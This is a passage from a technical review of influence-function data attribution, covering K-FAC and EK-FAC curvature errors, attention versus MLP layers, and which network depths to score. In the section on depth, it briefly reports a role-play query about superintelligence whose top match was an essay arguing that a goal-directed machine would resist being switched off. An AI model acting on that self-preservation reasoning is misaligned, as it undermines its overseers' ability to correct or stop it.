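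The two tables can disagree because curvature error depends on the size of the curvature estimates, whereas the LDS depends only on how the influence scores rank subsets of the data. If K-FAC estimated every curvature at half its true value, the error would be 1 for every gradient. All the influence scores would double, but the ranking and the LDS would stay the same.

Early in training, the Gauss-Newton step had the opposite effect, adding 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the LDS loss. $R$ was relatively large at that stage because the predictions were still poor. It is still surprising that keeping $R$ helped, since it can produce negative curvature. $R$ may have helped because it also contains positive curvature that $G$ misses. The finding matters only for predicting the results of retraining. For the PBRF, $G$ is the correct matrix by definition, so this step loses no accuracy.

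### Why depth makes the links between layers matter more

A chain of layers with one weight each shows the problem. The output is $u=w_L\cdots w_2w_1x$. Suppose that $x$ and all the weights equal 1 and the loss is half the squared error. A small increase in any weight then has the same effect on the output, so every entry of $G$ is 1. For two layers,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_{\text{separate}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

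The true curvature is 2 when both weights rise together and zero when one rises as the other falls by the same amount. Without the links between layers, the curvature comes out as 1 in both cases. With eight layers, the true curvature is 8 when all the weights move together and zero in the seven perpendicular directions, but the separate blocks give 1 in every direction. K-FAC is exact within each layer here, so all of the error comes from leaving out the links between layers.

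Real layers overlap less than this, but the number of links between them still grows much faster than the number of layers, from one link for two layers to 28 for eight. Hong and colleagues found that the fraction of the Gauss-Newton Hessian outside the layer blocks rose strongly with depth, rose gradually with width and fell slightly during training. At a width of 16, separating the layers accounted for 9% of the LDS loss at a depth of 1, 25% at a depth of 4 and about the same share at a depth of 8.

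### Correcting the scale but not the direction

EK-FAC and K-FAC use the same directions but assign them different curvature values. Hong and colleagues compared both sets of values with the eigenvalues of the exact layer blocks. EK-FAC's values were consistently closer, and its advantage grew with depth.

The overlap between the top 20% of eigenvectors from each exact layer block and the corresponding Kronecker directions rose during training and fell with depth. EK-FAC can't correct this mismatch in directions, because it changes only the curvature values.

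This also limits the usefulness of an error bound in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. For any vector $v$, the bound on the error in EK-FAC's inverse-Hessian-vector product is

$$\big\lVert(\Lambda_{\text{true}}+\lambda I)^{-1}-(\Lambda_{\text{EK}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\big\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$$

where $\Lambda_{\text{true}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{EK}}$ contain the true and estimated curvature values. The derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the right eigenvectors. But EK-FAC measures curvature correctly along its own directions, apart from sampling error, so if those were the right eigenvectors, the bound would be close to zero. The bound therefore leaves out the main source of error within a layer.

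### What may carry over to transformers

The digit networks have no attention layers, don't apply the same weights to many tokens, and are millions of times smaller than a large language model. In a transformer, the steps could easily rank differently by how much they reduce accuracy, though some of the reasons behind the results should still apply.

Like the digit networks after 10 passes, language models are far from perfect at predicting their training data, so $R$ may be substantial. The ReLU result also applies only partly to transformers. In *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024) derived the Hessian of a single attention layer with a squared-error loss. $R$ is zero within the value matrix's block, as in a ReLU network, but not within the query or key blocks, because those matrices affect the output through the softmax, the nonlinear function that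 turns attention scores into weights. In a full transformer, changes to an early MLP layer also pass through the softmaxes of later attention layers, so $R$ is unlikely to be exactly zero within that layer's block either.

Some evidence about the links between layers comes from training. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 150 million parameters using Gauss-Newton updates, with and without the links. The model reached a target loss in 54 steps with the links and 78 without them, still far fewer than the 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimiser. Without the links, they had to allow smaller steps to keep training stable. The chain of one-weight layers suggests that this is because each layer's update is calculated to remove the whole error by itself, so eight layers together overshoot eightfold.

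Needing 1.4 times as many steps is a modest penalty, but it may not reflect how much the approximation affects attribution. An optimiser recalculates its update at every step and can correct earlier errors, but an influence score uses the inverse Hessian only once, so any error in it stays in the score.

The evidence on K-FAC's curvature values is mixed. In a GPT-2 model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between EK-FAC and K-FAC scores. With the same damping, EK-FAC's top ten sentences contained the relevant grammatical construction only slightly more often than K-FAC's, at an average of 56.1% compared with 55.9%. For image-generating diffusion models, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that EK-FAC improved attribution in every configuration tested against K-FAC. It did not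 measure how accurate either curvature estimate was.

Damping may explain why the difference was so small in GPT-2. Suppose the true curvature along a direction is 0.001 and K-FAC estimates 0.0002. Without damping, K-FAC gives that direction five times too much weight. Adding damping of 0.001 to both values reduces that factor to about 1.7. The digit experiment used no damping, so it may exaggerate how much K-FAC's errors reduce accuracy in ordinary use. But the close agreement in GPT-2 doesn't show that either method was accurate, because both use the same directions and drop the same links.

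ASTRA corrects both the directions and the missing links, and the gains Wang and colleagues got from it suggest that those shared errors also matter outside the digit experiment. ASTRA still uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so it can't recover accuracy lost by discarding $R$.

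## MLP layers compared with attention layers

Attention layers hold between a quarter and a third of the weights in a transformer's blocks. Many influence calculations leave these layers out, which treats their weights as frozen. Researchers can estimate curvature for attention too, but they disagree about how to do it, and there is little evidence about how much leaving attention out changes the rankings of training examples.

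### Fitting EK-FAC to an attention layer

An attention head multiplies each token's vector $x_t$ by three matrices to get a query $W_Qx_t$, a key $W_Kx_t$ and a value $W_Vx_t$. It then gives each pair of tokens a score:

$$s_{tj}=\frac{(W_Qx_t)^\top(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax turns the scores for token $t$ into attention weights $\alpha_{tj}$ that add up to 1. The head averages the values using those weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream.

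All four attention matrices are linear maps, so a single token's gradient is the outer product of an input and an error signal, as in an MLP layer. EK-FAC therefore works the same way. The input is the token's vector for $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the weighted average of the values for $W_O$.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to pretraining documents. They used only MLP parameters and wrote that EK-FAC is "not properly defined for the attention layers". They cite Grosse and colleagues for this claim, but Grosse and colleagues said they left out attention because it has a smaller share of the parameters and because of earlier evidence about where models store facts. The claim is true of the attention operation as a whole, because the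 softmax is not linear. But the weights that need a curvature estimate are all in the matrices around the softmax.

A more serious difficulty is that queries and keys affect the output only through their product. Suppose a head has one query weight and one key weight, both equal to 1. Raising both by 1% raises every attention score by about 2%, while raising one and lowering the other by 1% leaves the scores almost unchanged. All entries of the curvature matrix are therefore equal, as in the two-layer chain in the previous section. If a query and a training example both have gradient (1, 1), the correct influence score with almost no damping is 1, but treating the two weights as separate blocks gives 2, because the same change in the attention pattern is counted twice, once through the queries and once through the keys.

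Larger heads have the same problem in many directions at once. In the classic design, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the keys leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A head with $d_k=128$ therefore has 16,384 such flat directions, which a curvature estimate with separate blocks generally treats as curved.

Query and key gradients can also be very small even when the attention pattern matters a great deal. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, derive the gradient of the log of the attention weight on a chosen token $j^*$. With respect to the query vector, it is

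$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(k_{j^*}-\sum_j\alpha_{tj}k_j\Big)$$

where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$. With two tokens and an attention weight of 0.5 on the chosen one, the bracket is half the difference between the two keys. With a weight of 0.99, it is a hundredth of that difference. The gradient of the ordinary loss passes through the same softmax, so it shrinks too. Once a head has settled firmly on a pattern, training examples that use the pattern contribute little through $W_Q$ and $W_K$, though they can still contribute through $W_V$ and $W_O$.

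### Separate, joint and merged fits

Bao and colleagues fit EK-FAC separately to each head's query, key and value matrices, reasoning that these weights operate independently. The multiplications are independent, but their effects on the output depend on one another.

Chen and colleagues fit queries and keys jointly. They wanted to find the training examples behind particular attention heads, such as *previous-token heads*, which attend to the token just before the current one. Such a head's attention pattern depends entirely on its queries and keys, so ignoring the link between them would be a serious omission. They stack the two matrices and estimate one covariance matrix for both sets of error signals:

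$$W_{\text{joint}}=\begin{pmatrix}W_Q\\W_K\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb{E}[\delta_Q\delta_Q^\top]&\mathbb{E}[\delta_Q\delta_K^\top]\\ \mathbb{E}[\delta_K\delta_Q^\top]&\mathbb{E}[\delta_K\delta_K^\top]\end{pmatrix}$$

Queries and keys have the same input, so they share a single input covariance matrix $A$. The off-diagonal blocks of $S$ represent the link between queries and keys, which fitting them separately would set to zero.

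K-FAC assumes a linear map with trainable weights, and stacking $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keeps the map linear. Chen and colleagues reject fitting the curvature of the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, although only the product affects the output, because training adjusts the two matrices rather than their product, and the attention scores are quadratic in those weights.

The joint fit may still miss much of the link between queries and keys. Its off-diagonal blocks pair the query and key signals of the same token, whereas an attention score pairs one token's query with another token's key. In a previous-token head, a change in how strongly token 8 attends to token 7 affects token 8's query signal and token 7's key signal. Token 8's own key signal comes mostly from token 9, which attends to it. If the query and key signals at the same position are uncorrelated, the off-diagonal blocks are zero and the eigenvectors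 of $S$ separate into query directions and key directions, so re-measuring the curvature along them cannot restore the link.

The main retraining experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compare high-influence examples with random ones. The results support the scores overall but don't show how much the joint fit contributes.

Values and outputs also act through a product, $W_OW_V$, so fitting them separately can cause the same double counting. Chen and colleagues keep them separate because $W_V$ acts on individual tokens' vectors, while $W_O$ acts on averages over many tokens, so a shared input covariance would be wrong for one of them. For *induction heads*, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, they add separate scores for the stacked queries and keys, the values, and the outputs. They argue that the remaining links are negligible because the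 stacked block includes the strongest one. The two-weight example suggests that the link between values and outputs could be just as strong.

Some models store the query, key and value matrices of all their heads as one large matrix because this is faster. According to Bao and colleagues, the open-source influence library Kronfluence fits EK-FAC to the merged matrix as a single block. They consider this a departure from the intended block structure, and their own code splits the matrix first. But the merged fit keeps covariances between queries and keys that their version discards, so by the reasoning in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* it could be more accurate. Bao and colleagues don't expect the choice to change the scores much, because they found that attention contributed little to influence.

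The choice of blocks also affects storage. The table applies the earlier storage formula, $1+P/M+M/P$, to a model whose token vectors have length $d$.

| Block | Shape | EK-FAC storage relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One square attention matrix | $d\times d$ | 3 |
| Queries and keys of all heads | $d\times 2d$ | 3.5 |
| Queries, keys and values of all heads | $d\times 3d$ | 4.33 |
| One MLP matrix | $d\times 4d$ | 5.25 |

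EK-FAC therefore needs less storage per weight for attention layers than for MLP layers, unless the implementation stores a separate copy of the input eigenvectors for each head. With 32 heads, one head's query matrix has the shape $d\times d/32$, and EK-FAC would need 33 times as much storage as the weights, almost all of it for the $d\times d$ matrix of input eigenvectors. The queries, keys and values of every head in a layer have the same input, so they can share one copy of this matrix, which reduces the ratio for those three sets of weights to about 1.4.

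### What happens when attention is left out

In Bao and colleagues' Penn Treebank experiment, leaving out the attention layers lowered EK-FAC's Spearman correlation with the reference from 0.612 to 0.523. Dropping the Hessian lowered it much more.

They conclude that attention has 25% of the analysed parameters but contributes "only 14.5% of the total influence". The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at 14.5%, but the figure matches the relative fall in the correlation:

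$$\frac{0.612-0.523}{0.612}=0.145$$

This figure depends on the type of correlation used, so it is not a share of influence. The Pearson correlation fell by only 7.9%, from 0.646 to 0.595.

A fall in correlation also tends to understate how much the omitted part contributes. Suppose the correct score is the sum of an MLP part and an attention part that vary independently and by the same amount. Attention then accounts for half of the variation, but leaving it out lowers the Pearson correlation only from 1 to 0.71, a fall of 29%. By the same calculation, attention would account for about 27% of the variation if the correlation fell by 14.5%, and about 15% if it fell by 7.9%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because real scores aren't the sum of two independent parts. But the experiment doesn't establish that attention matters less than its share of the parameters would suggest.

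The "MLP-only" version may not have left out all of attention either. At the model's width of 256, a standard block has 524,288 MLP weights and 262,144 attention weights, so attention should have a third of the total. Bao and colleagues instead report about 1.18 million MLP parameters and 0.39 million attention parameters. Those numbers fit a two-block model if the attention output matrix counts as part of the MLP:

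$$2\times 9\times 256^2=1{,}179{,}648,\qquad 2\times 3\times 256^2=393{,}216$$

The description of the code supports this reading. Users label a merged query, key and value matrix as attention and any ordinary linear matrix as an MLP. If the same labels applied in the experiment, the correlation of 0.523 comes from a calculation that left out the query, key and value matrices but included the attention output matrices.

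The main results table has no error bars, but the appendix gives standard deviations across the ten queries. They are about 0.09 for both versions, as large as the fall in the correlation. If the two sets of results were independent, the fall would be about 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 28% of the full correlation. Attention probably makes a difference, but its size is very uncertain. Both versions used the same queries, so comparing them query by query would have given a more precise estimate than comparing the two averages.

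The experiment did not test attention layers alone. If attention alone had reached a correlation of 0.5, the two kinds of layer would largely duplicate each other, and the small fall would not be evidence that MLP layers matter more. The experiment also measured only solver accuracy, so it did not test whether leaving out attention makes the scores worse at predicting the result of retraining.

### Which matrices recognise a training example

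Hinterleitner and colleagues compared individual attention and MLP matrices, using cosine similarity without a Hessian. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a language model with public training data. The model has 16 blocks, each with four attention matrices and three MLP matrices called gate, up and down. Including the token embedding, it has 113 matrices.

They took 988 prompt-response pairs from the model's fine-tuning data and made two queries from each. For the paraphrased query, GPT-4o-mini reworded both the prompt and the response. For the model-written query, OLMo wrote its own response to the reworded prompt. They then used a keyword search to choose five candidate training examples for each query, always including the original. A matrix passed the test if, among its gradients for the five candidates, the one for the original was most similar to its gradient for the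 query. Random guessing would pass 20% of the time.

The table gives the proportion of queries passed, averaged over the 16 blocks for the attention and MLP matrices.

| Gradient used | Weights per matrix | Paraphrased | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP gate | 16.8 million | 0.992 | 0.256 |
| Attention query | 4.2 million | 0.976 | 0.255 |
| MLP up | 16.8 million | 0.991 | 0.247 |
| Attention output | 4.2 million | 0.992 | 0.245 |
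| MLP down | 16.8 million | 0.993 | 0.235 |
| Token embedding | 103 million | 0.993 | 0.231 |
| Full gradient | 1.2 billion | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Attention key | 4.2 million | 0.916 | 0.208 |
| Attention value | 4.2 million | 0.980 | 0.198 |

The paraphrased queries were so easy that they could not separate most of the matrices. There were few failures, and some came from prompts where GPT-4o-mini had carried out the instruction instead of rewording it, for example by translating a German sentence.

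On the model-written queries, the full gradient scored 0.218, little better than guessing. With 988 queries, random guessing would have a standard error of about 0.013, so this score is less than one and a half standard errors above chance. The MLP matrices averaged 0.246 and the attention matrices 0.227, but the difference within attention was larger. Query and output matrices did about as well as MLP matrices, while key and value matrices were close to chance. All four attention matrices are the same size, so size doesn't explain this difference. The token embedding, by far the largest matrix, also did worse than the much smaller query matrices.

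Hinterleitner and colleagues suggest that the less informative matrices dilute the full gradient. This is plausible because the cosine between full gradients gives the most weight to the matrices with the largest gradients. A Hessian-aware score would rescale each matrix's contribution by its curvature, so the matrices might rank differently with EK-FAC.

The test also assumes that the original example should always rank first. This is reasonable for a paraphrase, but when OLMo writes its own answer, it may draw more on another candidate or on none of the five. A score near chance could then mean that the original had little influence on the answer, not that the gradients failed to detect it.

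A matrix's depth made no difference on the paraphrased queries. On the model-written ones, matrices in the first and last blocks did better than those in the middle. In the later blocks, only the MLP and attention query matrices improved again, while the other attention matrices stayed the same or got worse. Hinterleitner and colleagues suggest that the early blocks stay close to the input tokens and the late ones to the output tokens, while the middle blocks represent more abstract meaning.

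### Selecting matrices and projecting gradients

They also used a greedy search to find the best combination of matrices, starting with none and repeatedly adding whichever of the 113 improved accuracy the most. The search took only a few minutes because they had already calculated the dot products and norms for every matrix.

On the paraphrased queries, accuracy peaked at 0.998 with less than 5% of the parameters. On the model-written queries, a small combination of matrices reached about 0.36. This is about 1.65 times the full gradient's accuracy, though Hinterleitner and colleagues describe it as nearly double. Adding more matrices after the peak lowered accuracy towards that of the full gradient.

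The search chose matrices by their accuracy on the same 988 examples used to measure the final result, and the paper describes no held-out set. Some of the gain is probably due to chance. If none of the 113 matrices were informative and their errors were independent, the best one would still score about 0.23, and a combination of matrices that scored well by chance could score higher. An accuracy of 0.36 is far enough above this that part of the gain is probably real, but the combination would probably do worse on new examples. Selecting matrices on half of the examples and testing them on the other half would have taken only a few more minutes.

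Random projection did no better than the full gradient. On the paraphrased queries, projections 1% the size of the full gradient reproduced its similarity scores almost perfectly, but those scores were close to chance. When the greedy search aimed to reproduce the full gradient's scores on the model-written queries, it matched them less closely than random projection did but was better at finding the original examples.

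Calculating the dot products and running the search took about four hours on the paraphrased queries, compared with more than 900 hours for the random projections. Saving each projected gradient for reuse would have reduced this to about 300 hours, but there was not enough storage. However, the projections were still large, since 1% of 1.2 billion is 12 million numbers per example. Bao and colleagues used only 4,096 dimensions for TRAK, though for a much smaller model, so these times are little guide to how long projection methods normally take.

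The dot products also cover only the queries and candidates in the test, so a search through new data needs new gradients for the selected matrices. If one of those matrices is in an early block, backpropagation has to run through nearly the whole model to reach it.

### The case for using only MLP layers

The OLMo results show that a matrix's size is a poor guide to how useful its gradient is. This weakens the most common argument for leaving out attention, which is that MLP layers hold most of the parameters (two thirds of the block weights in the classic design and three quarters in the OLMo model). Vitel and Chhabra also found attention gradients useful for detecting harmful training examples in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared several groups of attention layers with the embedding and classification layers but had no MLP group, so their results can't show whether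 attention or MLP gradients work better.

Saving memory and compute is a better reason to leave out attention layers, though how much this helps depends on which resource is scarce. In the classic transformer design, EK-FAC stores $12d^2$ numbers for one block's attention matrices and $42d^2$ for its MLP matrices, so including attention increases curvature storage by 29%. That can be a burden for a large model. Ruis and colleagues estimated about 320 billion EK-FAC numbers for their 35-billion-parameter model, although calculating document gradients was still the bottleneck.

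Most of the computation remains when the attention layers are left out, because gradients still have to pass backwards through them to reach the MLP layers below. In the Penn Treebank experiment, leaving them out cut the time to fit EK-FAC by only 2%, from 1.17 to 1.14 hours, and the time per query by 26%, from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds.

Including attention layers adds the most memory overhead in query batching. A rank-32 approximation of an $M\times P$ matrix stores $32(M+P)$ numbers, so approximating a small matrix takes more memory relative to its size than approximating a large one. The four attention matrices need $32\times 8d$ numbers per block, and the two MLP matrices need $32\times 10d$. Including attention therefore increases the memory for each query by 80%, so a fixed amount of memory holds only about 56% as many queries in each pass over the training data.

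The remaining argument is that models store facts in their MLP layers. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives this some support. It disabled the MLP layers, the attention layers or both in a span of adjacent blocks, and measured how much more this affected factual tokens than function words. The difference was 9.85 for MLP layers, 7.06 for attention layers and 9.82 for both. The difference for attention layers was therefore more than 70% as large as for MLP layers. The two separate differences also clearly don't sum to the difference for both, which is another reason not to remove one kind of layer to estimate how influence is divided between them.

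Disabling a layer shows that the trained model uses it, but not that the relevant training examples mainly changed that layer's weights. To recall where a person was born, a model has to move information about the person to the position where it predicts the place, and training can improve this step by changing attention weights. An MLP-only score leaves out any influence that comes from changing attention weights, though it still reflects attention indirectly, because attention affects the activations and error signals in every MLP gradient.

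This loss may be acceptable for a query about a fact, but it is harder to justify for behaviour that depends on where the model attends, such as copying a name from earlier in the prompt. Chen and colleagues scored training examples using only the weights of one attention head, all of which an MLP-only calculation would have held fixed. Removing the highest-scoring examples delayed the head's formation, while removing random ones had little effect.

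## Early, middle and late layers

A researcher who lacks the computing resources to use every layer has to choose a depth as well as a type of layer. Published advice has moved from the last layer to the first and then to the middle, but none of these choices has performed best in every test.

### From the last layer to the word embeddings

Early studies of large classifiers usually used only the last layer's gradient because it is easy to compute. It is the outer product of the final activations and the error in the model's output, both of which come from a single forward pass. With two classes and activations of length 1,024, each example's gradient has 2,048 numbers.

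Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that the last layer was a bad choice because the gradients of different training examples largely cancel out there. They illustrated this with a model in which each training example has its own feature and weight, but all the examples share one bias, a parameter that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. The weights can fit the data without the bias, so the bias stays at zero throughout training. Most examples still push it up or down, so it adds a term to the dot product of nearly every pair of examples, even though it has no effect on the model.

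They measure cancellation in a set of weights $W$ by comparing the total push from the training examples with the distance the weights actually moved between checkpoints:

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_i\eta_c\,\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

If 1,000 examples each push a weight up by 1 and 990 each push it down by 1, the pushes total 1,990 but the net movement is 10, a ratio of 199. Weights with a high ratio may give many examples large scores while explaining little of what the model learned.

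Later layers may be less useful for estimating influence because different examples share more of the model's processing there. In a small convolutional network that sorted news stories by topic, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

Yeh and colleagues tested the scores with top-k removal, which should lower the probability of the correct class, and by deleting the most harmful examples, which should raise it. The table gives the average change in that probability for the news classifier, using TracIn scores from different layers.

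| Layers used | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples deleted | Harmful examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two layers with the least cancellation gave the best results, but cancellation and performance were only loosely related. The third layer had the highest cancellation ratio, yet the last layer was worse at finding harmful examples, and all the layers together found them as well as the first layer alone. The evidence about biases is clearer. The network had only 102 biases among more than 21,000 parameters outside the embeddings, but leaving them out of the score nearly doubled the effect of deleting helpful examples, from −0.036 to −0.065.

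In a language model, the first layer is the word embedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The table is large, but an example's gradient is zero for every token that the example doesn't contain. The dot product therefore reduces to a sum over the tokens that the query and the training example share:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{WE}}(z_m)=\sum_{w\,\in\,z_q\cap z_m} g_{q,w}^\top\,g_{m,w}$$

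Here $g_{q,w}$ and $g_{m,w}$ are the two gradients for the embedding of token $w$.

Gradient similarity at the embedding layer depends on context as well as shared words, because the gradients reach the embeddings through all the later layers. Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for "not" in pairs of sentences. The similarity was 0.34 when both sentences used the word for an ordinary negation and had the same label, but −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Sentences with no words in common can still influence each other through the tokens that mark the start and end of every input.

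The main deletion tests used the transformers BERT and RoBERTa, which Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned as classifiers. Each cell gives the change after deleting helpful examples, then after deleting harmful ones. The word-overlap score is a last-layer score that replaces the similarity between activations with TF-IDF.

| Task and model | Last layer | Word overlap | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
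| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013, +0.023 | −0.067, +0.063 | −0.100, +0.149 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021, +0.028 | −0.090, +0.072 | −0.166, +0.130 |
| Sentence inference, BERT | +0.006, +0.026 | −0.004, +0.005 | −0.198, +0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001, +0.003 | −0.001, +0.006 | −0.030, +0.033 |

In the first two tests, deleting ten training examples chosen with the embeddings changed the prediction more than deleting 100 chosen with the last layer. The sentence-inference test used only the ten token positions with the largest gradients in each example, to save time.

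Because these results come from retraining, they are good evidence that embeddings beat the last layer for this kind of classifier. But the transformer tests included no scores from the layers in between, so they don't show that the first layer is best. Some of the advantage comes from matching words, since the word-overlap score beat the last layer on two of the three tasks with BERT. When Yeh and colleagues restricted the search to the training comments with the least word overlap and froze the embeddings during training, the effect of deleting helpful examples shrank to −0.018, which was still larger than the last layer's −0.006. They say their case against the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

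### Depth in a pretrained language model

Grosse and colleagues studied how influence is distributed across the layers of a model that generates text. EK-FAC gives each layer its own term in the influence score, so they could measure how much each layer contributed to a training sequence's influence. For 50 random queries to their 52-billion-parameter model, they took the 500 most influential sequences and divided the network into nine blocks by depth. On average, the influence was spread almost evenly over the blocks.

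Individual queries had much less even patterns:

| Kind of query | Where the influence was concentrated |
|---|---|
| Memorised quotation, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina* | Upper layers |
| Simple fact, such as what water is composed of | Upper layers |
| Arithmetic word problem or computer code | Middle layers |
| Translation from English to Mandarin | Middle layers |
| Role-play as an AI with its own goals | Middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers |

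A model with 810 million parameters had roughly the same patterns but less consistently.

They then recalculated the scores using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the inflation query, the top results from the lower and upper thirds were both about consumer price indices. The middle third's top result was a list of economic indicators, including the trade deficit and consumer confidence, that did not mention the consumer price index by name. For a role-playing query about superintelligence, the upper third's top result was a passage about business organisations that shares the words "survive and thrive" with the model's answer. The middle third's was an essay arguing that a machine with a goal would try to stop people from switching it off.

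This fits Hinterleitner and colleagues' suggestion that the middle layers are less tied to the input and output tokens than the early or late layers.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a deletion test. Grosse and colleagues judged how abstract the matches were by reading them, and they show the results for only two queries. To save computation, they rescored only the 10,000 sequences that ranked highest with all the layers. A sequence with a strong effect through the middle layers could have missed that list if other layers cancelled it out. Still, the results are a good reason not to use the last layer alone for a language model, because the quotation and the arithmetic problem depend on different parts of the network.

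### Removing mislabelled examples

Vitel and Chhabra returned to classifiers but used larger models and compared layers at more depths. They used up to 4,500 training examples from each of eight tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B using LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of every attention layer.

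Next, they scored each training example by its estimated influence on 500 validation examples, using the gradient dot product, cosine similarity and DataInf. They computed separate scores for the word embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers and the classification head, which turns the final activations into a label. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured accuracy on 500 test examples. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

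The table shows which layers worked best for each method. The win rate, in brackets, is the share of comparisons with the other layers that these layers won. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Attention layers | DataInf | Dot product | Cosine | Classification head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 18–23 (0.55) | Embeddings (0.54) | 12–17 (0.56) | 0.15–0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | 4–7 (0.58) | 0–7 (0.54) | 0–7 (0.53) | 0.15–0.18 |
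| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0–6 and 14–20 (0.49) | 7–13 (0.57) | 14–20 (0.61) | 0.16–0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 8–15 (0.60) | 0–7 (0.61) | 0–7 (0.60) | 0.09–0.20 |

The classification head was nearly always among the worst choices, which agrees with Yeh and colleagues' findings. The dot product's result on RoBERTa-Large, the model most like the ones they used, also agrees with theirs. In the other tests, attention layers usually did as well as the embeddings or better. On Mistral, the best layers led to accuracies 10% to 15% higher than the worst ones.

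Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are often more reliable than embeddings. The table supports a looser version of this claim, since the best layers were in the first half of Llama and Mistral, mostly around the middle of Qwen, and in the second half of RoBERTa. Many of the differences are also small. With DataInf, three of Qwen's four groups of attention layers were within 0.01 of each other.

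On Llama, no choice of method and layers beat removing 30% of the examples at random. DataInf with layers 4–7 came closest. It did better than random removal on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (63.0% compared with 56.3%), but worse at spotting duplicate questions (77.5% compared with 80.2%). Many of the mislabelled examples had very high scores, so the filter kept them.

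Vitel and Chhabra suspect that Llama's smaller number of layers is responsible. In a follow-up, they used only the adapter weights beside the value matrices in layers 8 and 9 and replaced averaging with a voting scheme. Cosine similarity then beat random removal, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.009 for the two layers. They had chosen those layers for catching the most flipped labels, but a user with real data wouldn't know which labels were wrong. They had also tried 18 combinations of method, voting scheme and layer, and correcting for that many comparisons would raise both p-values above 0.1.

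### Cancellation as a guide to choosing layers

In the same experiment, cancellation did not reliably predict which layers work. If cancellation makes the scores less reliable, higher cancellation ratios should go with lower accuracy after filtering, but the Spearman correlation between the two was only between −0.4 and 0.3. The embeddings did have the lowest ratios, at 3.5 on Mistral, compared with about 16 to 18 for the attention layers and 20.5 for the head.

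Vitel and Chhabra also point out that a ratio for a whole layer can obscure differences between individual weights. The gradients did not cancel at all for most embedding weights, but they cancelled completely for some.

Vitel and Chhabra's measurement differs from the original, in which Yeh and colleagues added up changes over several checkpoints. Vitel and Chhabra used one checkpoint and froze the embeddings during training. Frozen weights don't change, so the original ratio would have required dividing by zero. Even so, a measure that barely predicts accuracy is not much help in choosing layers.

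They support this with a counterexample theorem. The theorem covers a case with one clean and one mislabelled training example, and two parameters, one with moderate and one with extreme cancellation. In this case, there is a validation example for which using both parameters separates the two training examples' scores more than using the moderate one alone.

Suppose the mislabelled example has gradient (−3, −5) and the clean one (1, 4.99). The ratio is 2 for the first parameter and 999 for the second. For a validation example with gradient (1, 1), the first parameter alone gives scores of −3 and 1, a gap of 4. Adding the second parameter, which has extreme cancellation, changes the scores to −8 and 5.99. The gap widens to 13.99, which makes the mislabelled example easier to spot.

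However, the theorem is only about the size of the gap. If the validation gradient is (1, −1), the scores become 2 for the mislabelled example and −3.99 for the clean one. The gap is still larger than 4, but the filter would now remove the clean example. Vitel and Chhabra also acknowledge that the extra parameter sometimes narrows the gap. The theorem therefore shows that weights with high cancellation shouldn't always be excluded, but it can't show that including them usually helps, and the weak correlations are better evidence than the theorem.

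They propose the *noise detection rate* instead, the share of mislabelled examples that fall in the lowest-scoring 30%. With averaged scores, its correlation with accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7. Computing the rate takes no retraining, but it requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a researcher has to corrupt some labels on purpose.

### How far the layers agree

Vitel and Chhabra also correlated the scores computed from different layers for the same training examples. With the dot product, the layers fell into early, middle and late groups, with scores that correlated strongly within each group and only weakly between groups. In the late layers, scores from different methods also correlated with one another, and DataInf's were especially close to the dot product's. Cosine similarity's scores correlated less with those of the other methods.

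Agreement between neighbouring layers is expected from a transformer's design. Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so adjacent layers receive similar inputs and error signals. These changes add up over many blocks, so distant layers can differ more.

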